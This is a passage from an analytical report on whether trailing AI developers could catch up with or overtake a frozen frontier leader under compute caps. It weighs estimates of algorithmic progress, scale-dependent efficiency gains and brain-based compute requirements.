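The formula treats everything a trailing developer gets from the leaders as ending on the day of the cap. In practice, the developer could still read their papers and query the models they sell, and would go on learning until it had used up what they had to teach. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a process of this kind. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a follower's progress into its own research, at speed r, and diffusion from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, and r stays constant,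 the follower catches up after T* months:

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/r)

Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the gap narrows, so the follower needs its own research to close the rest. Without that research, the gap keeps shrinking but never disappears. This describes the ceiling thesis better than the "never" entries in the table, where a trailing developer stays at its starting point, because a follower that only copies should at least approach the level of what it copies.

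Gan starts from AI Futures Project's judgement that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and works backwards to the share of the follower's progress that must come from diffusion. That share is 94 per cent for a follower four months behind, 80 per cent for one six months behind and 58 per cent for one eight months behind. Because these percentages follow from the year that Gan assumed, they are not evidence of how much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones.

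The same model covers a leader that slows down without stopping. If the leader advances at speed v, the gap moves towards (v − r)/δ, so the leader stays in front as long as v is at least r. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full pace. Research speed in his model rises with the square root of compute, so the leader could match that pace with less than 1 per cent of its compute, compared with the 50 per cent it uses at full speed. On these numbers, the 5 per cent of compute for capabilities work in AI Futures Project's proposed rule would keep the United States ahead, though by a shrinking margin. If the leader uses only 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

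### Why the lag is not the overtaking time

News reports and policy papers usually express the gap between leaders and followers as a lag, which is the time the leader took to cover that gap. The lag doesn't measure how soon a follower would overtake a leader that has stopped, because that depends on how long the follower will take to cover the gap alone.

Converting one into the other is straightforward. Let g_L be the leader's former growth rate in logarithmic terms, meaning the natural logarithm of the factor by which its effective compute grew each year. A lag of L years then corresponds to an advantage R whose logarithm is g_L × L. Putting this into the crossing formula gives

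T = L × g_L / g_F

where g_F = ln c + (1 − s) ln a, the follower's own logarithmic growth rate after the stop.

Chinese models, for example, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the leader's training compute had been growing fourfold a year, the pace Pilz and colleagues give for the largest models since 2010, and its methods had been improving sixfold a year. Its effective compute would have grown 24-fold a year, and g_L would be about 3.2. If the follower's compute then grew 2.5-fold a year and half of the efficiency gain survived the stop, g_F would be about 1.8. The ratio is roughly 1.75, so a follower seven months behind would overtake the leader in just over 12 months.

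The overtaking time equals the lag only if the follower can keep up the leader's former pace by itself. Gan finds that a follower six months behind catches up in six months if it was keeping pace entirely through its own research. The overtaking time can also be shorter than the lag. When Gan gives the follower as much compute as the leader, the follower needs only 4.4 months, because its growing compute lets it make the same progress faster than the leader did.

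The developer with the shortest lag may not be the first to pass the frozen leader. In early December Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If Kimi's maker relied heavily on distillation and Amazon did not, a stop would slow Kimi's maker much more than Amazon, and Amazon could pass the leader first.

### What the formula leaves out

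Effective compute reduces every improvement to a single number. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that this hides two important differences, one of which is scale. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), most of the efficiency gain in one set of estimates for 2012 to 2023 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, so a small developer may gain much less than the overall figure.

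The other difference, also seen in distillation, is between matching existing capabilities and creating new ones. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models, fell 50-fold, but that better methods contributed little to the top scores. A trailing developer might therefore catch up with a frozen leader on schedule and then slow down sharply.

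Data could also run short. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast that developers might exhaust high-quality language data by 2026, and note that a developer with good data of its own could gain a considerable advantage. Better methods would partly offset a shortage, since they also reduce how much data a model needs.

The formula also treats c and a as constant and unrelated, but new methods come partly from experiments, and experiments need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress with experimental compute as its input. On that view, a shortage of chips would slow a trailing developer through both smaller training runs and fewer discoveries.

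A cap could also change investment. Investors who can no longer fund a better frontier model might move their money to a trailing developer still free to build one, which would raise c. They might equally expect governments to cap that developer next, and withdraw. Even a developer that has agreed to pause gets closer to overtaking if it keeps buying chips. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that breaks a joint pause at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that waits two years before breaking it needs only 5.7 months.

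Finally, the formula spreads progress evenly over the years, although a single discovery can bring several years' progress at once. A method that cut the compute requirement tenfold would offset an R of 10 as soon as the trailing developer had trained a model with it. Barnett considers a new and dramatically more efficient approach to AI speculative, but thinks it could make limits on training compute obsolete. If a trailing developer found such a method and kept it secret, its public models would lag as usual until it released one that was ahead.

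## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. Some of the disagreement is about data, but researchers also use "algorithmic progress" to mean different things: the fall in compute needed to match an existing capability, the efficiency of the leaders' newest methods, and the compute needed to reach capabilities that nobody has yet.

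### Separating methods from compute

New models usually combine better methods with more compute, so a higher score doesn't show how much each contributed. To separate them, researchers collect many models, record each one's training compute, release date and performance, and fit an equation. A simple version is

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the return to extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods, which rises over time. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

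Suppose that tripling the compute adds five points to a model's score, and that a year of better methods also adds five. Reaching last year's score then takes only a third of the compute. This estimate depends heavily on how many points each tripling adds. If tripling the compute added only 2.5 points, the same year of better methods would reduce the compute needed to a ninth.

### The historical baseline

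The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who studied about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection that researchers have long used for this purpose. Their starting point was a known scaling law for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

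L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers then treat better methods as if they increased the number of parameters and tokens each year. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, adding the two yearly growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

The equation was chosen from about 90 versions because it predicted held-out results well. It implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. The compute needed therefore falls about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three, with a range from 1.8 to a little over five. Increases in compute still improved performance more than better methods did over those years.

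The steady rate averages over a few large jumps. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a large part of the historical gain to the Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that language models still use. Another jump came in 2022, when researchers corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction alone reduced the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of two to four.

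The baseline covers only pretraining. It leaves out fine-tuning, prompting a model to reason step by step, and other later improvements, so it misses most of what made reasoning models better. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan similarly says that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do. Threefold is therefore probably too low for overall capability.

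### A common scale for benchmarks

To include those later gains, researchers need a measure of what finished models can do. Individual benchmarks are poor for this because models soon score close to 100 per cent, and old and new models have often not taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

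Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models were tested on some of the same benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

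On this scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. After allowing for growth in training compute, the researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year.

Their value of k is the weakest part of this estimate, and they acknowledge that much of their uncertainty comes from it. To learn how capability responds to compute alone, they needed models built by nearly the same methods at different sizes, and they had only 12, from three generations of Meta's Llama. They also left out models they knew to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose distillation.

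As a check, the researchers tracked individual capability levels and measured how quickly the compute needed to reach each one fell. The rates ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. They considered this method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

### Sixteenfold to sixtyfold

The highest prominent estimate uses that rejected method. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten tests. For each score on the index, the post fits a line through every model that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had.

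| Index score reached | Period | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | January – September 2025 | 5 | 26× |
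| 40 | January – September 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | February – September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |

Only one or two models set records at each score of 50 and above, so the author gave those scores no weight in the average. The weighted average, calculated on a logarithmic scale, is 57-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. The author's forecast for the following year was more cautious, at about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 200-fold.

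A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives a similar result. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, or nearly 50-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and running the whole index on it cost about $38 by the author's preferred estimate, against $3.40 for the older one. The two models' abilities were very close before the final stages of training.

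### The dispute over the high figure

One critic objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, models widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a level was trained inefficiently, any competently trained successor looks like a large advance. Grok 3 set the starting point for a score of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, although training had not become several times more efficient in that week.

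The author reran the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim that these models explained the result. The author also noted that scores of 30, 35 and 40, which neither model affects, give rates between 16-fold and 26-fold.

The post's author also recalculated each rate after removing one record-setting model at a time, which showed that some of the figures are fragile. At a score of 10, where there are only three such models, the yearly saving ranges from 1.15-fold to about ten-million-fold depending on which one is removed. The estimates are steadiest at scores of 5, 15 and 30, where they stay between eightfold and 26-fold. Those results support the median much better than they support the headline figure of 60.

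Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. Developers increasingly train for the tests that customers look at, and test questions end up in training data. The index also includes agentic tasks, which hardly anyone trained for in 2023. A newer model can therefore beat an older one on the index, using less compute, without being better at everything. The author acknowledged tuning and contamination as important limitations but did not adjust the numbers for them.

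The two also disagreed about reasoning. The author counts it as algorithmic progress because it lets a developer get more from the same training run, and argues that the cost of running a model to get an answer is usually small. In one study, using a language model to produce a working software exploit cost about $24. The critic replied that running costs matter for the hardest tasks that models can usefully do. Price data give some support to a lower rate. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work the post cites, found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition.

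The author includes distilled models on purpose. If the aim is to know how soon many people will have a capability, it doesn't matter whether developers reached it by learning from a stronger model or by discovering something new. This is reasonable for estimating when developers will match an existing capability, but the resulting rate is weak evidence of how fast the same developers could improve without a stronger model to learn from.

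By the end, the disagreement was fairly small. The author predicted that the lowest compute needed to reach a score of 65 would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. The critic added that even this would probably overstate real improvement in methods, for the reasons above. The evidence on catching up suggests a rate of ten- to twentyfold a year, though the true rate could be higher or lower.

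For a cap that lasted several years, the lower end may be the better guide. The savings in the table tend to be smaller for levels with more months of data. Scores of 15 and 20, with 28 months of data, show rates of 11 and nine, while most of the larger figures come from about a year or less. Developers may make the easiest savings soon after a level is first reached and then slow down. The data can't establish this, because faster progress in 2025 could also explain the pattern.

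### Efficiency at the frontier

The efficiency of the leaders' newest methods is much harder to observe from outside. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to explain how a company could calculate it. Suppose the company's best 2025 model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and its best 2026 model took 3 × 10²⁵. The company uses experiments at several sizes to estimate how much compute its 2025 methods would have needed to match the new model, and gets 10²⁶ FLOP. The new methods are therefore about three times as efficient. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies are based on calculations of this kind.

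Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because companies keep the experiments secret. When METR examined Anthropic's research this autumn, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

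The most direct public evidence comes from Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026. Kaplan wrote in the essay reported by 机器之心 that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run, even if it put no limits on its own research. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects progress to quicken as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

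Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to test new methods, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. The compute total for a finished model leaves out the earlier experiments, so a developer whose final training run was small may still have needed a lot of compute for research.

These statements are somewhat credible because they run against Anthropic's commercial interest. Anthropic has asked governments to lower the training compute at which safety rules apply from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and McCandlish expects the change to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'. But neither man gave a yearly rate. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that a statement about "most" Claude models is consistent with the largest ones having used more than 10²⁶. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took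 about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods introduced since then would reduce this to about 10²⁶.

Kaplan's account is hard to reconcile with that of Mertens and colleagues, who attributed 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute. The models they studied date from no later than March 2025, which explains part of the difference. Another possible reason is that outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's compute use, as McCandlish says they have. Analysts who overestimate a model's compute will credit scale with gains that came from better methods. The same error would make some published rates of algorithmic progress too low.

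Estimates based on data up to 2025 may also be out of date. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times.

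Whether the faster pace will last is uncertain. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later, may explain both speedups. If so, part of the recent acceleration came from a change that each company can make only once.

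Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster this year, but that capability scores have not accelerated to match. Measuring progress by loss would therefore show a much larger change this year than measuring it by benchmarks.

### What the overtaking thesis needs

To match a frozen leader, a trailing developer needs the compute required for a known capability to keep falling. The evidence for this decline is strong, and even at the lowest estimated rate, a tenfold gap in compute would close within a few years. But the high catch-up rates may not fully hold under a cap, because they come from years when developers trying to match an older model could often learn from newer and much stronger ones. Under a cap, the best model they could learn from would be the frozen one.

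To pass the leader, a trailing developer must reach a capability that nobody has demonstrated, with no stronger model to imitate and no proof that its compute is enough. The overtaking thesis depends on a fall in the compute needed to do this, and that is where the evidence is weakest. Nobody can measure the compute needed for a capability before someone reaches it, and the data available afterwards describe the compute needed to match it.

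Frontier efficiency is the closest substitute because it covers methods that took the leaders beyond anything that existed before. Anthropic's disclosures suggest that such methods can produce new capabilities even if training runs stop growing, which makes the overtaking thesis more plausible. But Anthropic has a leading laboratory's compute for experiments and its own unpublished results.

By nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic was behind OpenAI after reasoning models arrived, then sped up in late 2025 and overtook OpenAI, which was still improving. A developer can therefore lose its lead in general capability even while it keeps improving. But Anthropic was already one of the world's largest AI developers by then, so its example is weak evidence that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could do the same, and weaker evidence that a university group could.

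## How much efficiency gains help developers with little compute

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress implies that a better method helps a university group with a few dozen chips as much as it helps a laboratory with hundreds of thousands. The overtaking thesis similarly assumes that efficiency gains work with the amount of compute trailing developers have. If many of the gains appear only in very large training runs, the headline rates greatly overstate how much past progress has helped small developers.

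### Gains that grow with compute

Researchers usually compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. Some methods give the same gain however much compute the training run uses, while others give a scale-dependent gain, which grows with compute.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an old and a new method produce equally good models from 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by current standards. With more compute, both methods reduce the excess loss (the part of a model's prediction error that better training could remove), but the new method reduces it faster:

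old method: excess loss = 3 × (C/10¹⁶)^(−0.06)

new method: excess loss = 3 × (C/10¹⁶)^(−0.08)

| Training compute C (FLOP) | Excess loss, old method | Excess loss, new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.98 | 1.73 | 10× |
| 10²² | 1.31 | 0.99 | 100× |
| 10²⁵ | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1,000× |

On logarithmic axes, these are two straight lines that start at the same point and spread apart. A university group with 10¹⁹ FLOP can now train a model that used to take 10²⁰, and a leading laboratory with 10²⁵ FLOP can train one that used to take 10²⁸. Measured by the compute the old method would need, the laboratory's advantage has grown from a factor of 1 million to a factor of 100 million, even though neither has more compute than before.

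### Where the historical gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an older one and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

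Most components had small effects on efficiency. Changing the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, made training 1.87 times as efficient. A modern optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) made it 1.67 times as efficient, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44 times, and a newer activation function 1.17 times. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference.

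The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design for processing text. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but they measured only 7.9 times. Four changes made to Transformers since 2017 should together have multiplied efficiency by 3.55, but multiplied it by only 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines exaggerates how much of the car's improvement came from the engine.

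The team then added published estimates for better data, better tokenisers (the software that splits text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

To see whether scale could explain the rest, the researchers trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million. Excess loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for the Transformers, where C is training compute, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, much as in the invented example. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. Undoing the four later changes to the Transformer hardly altered its slope, which suggests that those changes help about equally at every size.

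The other scale-dependent change was the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, whose effect Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published scaling laws. The old and new recommendations give similar results in the range where researchers had tested the old one, and then diverge. Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gives this reconstruction:

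| Source of the gain | Factor at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Corrected balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
| Mixture-of-experts designs and smaller changes | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Because gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to only a 20-fold gain. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's Law would have given a 32-fold gain over ten years.

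The experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures are for about 60,000 times more compute than any run in the experiments. Small errors in the slopes can therefore change the total greatly. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves still fit the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

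The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all these variants. But researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute within the range tested, but the figure of 352 is a rough guess.

Some gains that the reconstruction treats as constant may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later papers on mixture-of-experts designs. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. In both papers, the gain grows with compute.

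### Progress that depends on the starting point

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress is hard to interpret when gains depend on scale. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018, invented nothing afterwards and trained larger models until 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold with that increase in scale, a standard analysis would show tenfold algorithmic progress.

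Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers of the same size, so that gain doesn't grow. A developer whose compute stayed fixed would not get the 63 per cent annual gain.

The baseline for a trailing developer facing a frozen leader is the best method already in use. If both train Transformers, the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs no longer helps the trailing developer catch up. That developer needs either more compute or a new method that works at the size it can train.

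### Methods that work at small scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could keep improving if compute stopped growing. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if its main benefit appears at high compute. They estimate from published results that the Transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold efficiency gain and mixture-of-experts designs a 7- to 11-fold gain, and they class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations they examined each gave less than a twofold gain.

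The experiments also included a small GPT-2-style model at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change to the model | Authors' classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
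| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention reorganises a calculation to suit the memory of modern chips. It saves time without reducing the number of operations, and it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. The last two rows show changes to the attention mechanism, which a Transformer uses to relate each token to earlier ones. Both changes made the smaller model much less efficient to train but barely changed the larger model's training efficiency.

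The pattern fits the classification, but the evidence is weak. Neither compute-dependent method outperformed the unmodified model at either size, so the experiment doesn't show that they would help a larger model. The runs were also only a twelfth as long as full training of the standard model, which takes about 600,000 steps. The combined gain from the methods classified as compute-independent nearly halved from the smaller model to the larger one. If that trend is real, those methods help small developers more than large ones.

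Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting chips would slow progress without stopping it. Small developers could still find and use improvements that don't depend on large amounts of compute, but they would struggle to get the larger gains that depend on scale.

### What this means for overtaking

The overtaking thesis is weakest for developers with very little compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise the results of Gundlach and colleagues as pretraining efficiency growth of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. The academic group in the earlier crossing-time table has a ten-thousandth of the leader's effective compute and a fixed budget that buys 40 per cent more compute each year. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, the group would catch up with a frozen leader in a little over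 seven years. At 1.5-fold, it would take about 12 years, even if the group lost nothing when the leaders stopped.

The difference is much smaller for a large trailing laboratory. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that the gain from the Transformer is about 2.4 times smaller than the leader's for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, and about 36 times smaller for one with a ten-thousandth. A Chinese company with a tenth of an American competitor's compute can still use most methods that work at large scale.

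DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model under American export controls, using 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* observes that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale. They helped DeepSeek because it was still a large developer, even though it trailed the frontier.

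Small developers have also gained more than the figure of 1.5 suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open project that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The post's guess is that this roughly 600-fold saving combines sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the chips and eightfold from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is about 100-fold, or a little under twofold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger gain, with algorithmic progress cutting the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

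The ablation experiments miss much of this because they don't vary the data. Anyone can use a good dataset unless it is proprietary. Some data improvements may even favour small runs. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out poor data helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

Reasoning and other later training are harder to assess because nobody has published a curve of their gains against compute. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably works better at scale. A model must solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models tend to stop improving much earlier. A commenter on the first version of the nanochat post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, argues that this kind of reinforcement learning lets a much smaller model match a larger one that has only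 been pretrained. Both may be right, in which case small developers could match older models with little compute but stall below the newest ones.

### If research turned towards small scale

Scale dependence in past methods may reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues start from the usual model, in which capability C is the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T:

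C = A × T

On this model, better algorithms improve capability without limit even if compute is fixed. They contrast it with an extreme case of scale dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until A equals T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing. If past progress worked like this, a developer that could not get more chips would eventually stop improving.

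But developers may have invented methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. A laboratory that expects ten times as much compute next year has little reason to spend this year perfecting small training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this effect of incentives on innovation directed technical change. If so, the historical record understates what people could achieve with limited compute if they focused on it.

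The argument is plausible but untested. Academics and volunteers have been short of compute for years, so they have already done some of the search for small-scale methods, though with far less money and fewer people than the large laboratories have. The argument also applies better to a worldwide limit on compute than to a cap on the leaders alone. A worldwide limit would push the whole field, including the leaders' own researchers, towards small runs. Under a cap on the leaders, a trailing company that was still buying chips would have the same reason as before to prefer methods that work at scale.

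Forethought draws the opposite policy conclusion from the same history. If past gains depended mostly on growing compute, a hard limit on the size of training runs would be more effective than earlier estimates implied, and governments would have less need to restrict research. This conclusion assumes that future methods will depend on scale as past ones did. Forethought warns that this assumption may fail, since the methods that become useful at a new scale need not resemble earlier ones.

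### How little compute could be enough

Even slow progress would eventually let small developers match a frozen frontier, if the compute needed could keep falling far enough. We can get a rough idea of how far it could fall from the human brain. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

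One of Carlsmith's four methods counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing one to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

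These figures are for running a mind, not training one. A person of about 30 has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so a brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would have used 10²⁴ FLOP to learn what that person knows. That is a twentieth of Aguirre's estimate for training GPT-4. A thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁴ operations per second, could do that much computation in about four months if they could share the work efficiently. Across the full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the total is between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

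The comparison assumes that a person's learning begins at birth. If millions of generations of evolution built much useful knowledge into the brain's structure, a machine without that structure might need far more training. The comparison also assumes that someone can find an algorithm as good as the brain's and run it efficiently on chips. The brain is evidence that such an algorithm exists, but not that anyone is close to finding it.

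The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the requirement is lower still. His *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) puts the number of signals at no more than 10¹⁴ a second and allows about one operation for each. He would then cut the result by a factor of perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip without simulating neurons. Similarly, a chip can multiply two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

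Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann, at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the software efficient. He estimates that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, far less than one would expect from its number of synapses. He does not justify the factor of 100, and he calls all his numbers rough estimates.

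He also rejects the idea that the brain evolved machinery too intricate to copy. He believes a small team could work out the necessary design by trial and error. If he is wrong, the brain's efficiency would do little to help a university group, because the hard part would be finding the design.

Byrnes notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for brains than for language models extrapolated to human level. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he predicts a later kind of AI that, unlike large language models, would not depend on training data for its capabilities and would need very little compute to learn from scratch. *Foom & Doom 1* describes an older version of this scenario, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

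Byrnes thinks the core algorithms of language models, apart from the Transformer itself, have become less than ten times as efficient since 2018. He expects people working on any one approach to reach its limits quickly. On his view, a trailing developer might gain little on a frozen leader for years and then leap past it with a new approach, rather than catch up steadily as the overtaking thesis describes. The history of language models offers almost no evidence about when that would happen, if it ever does.

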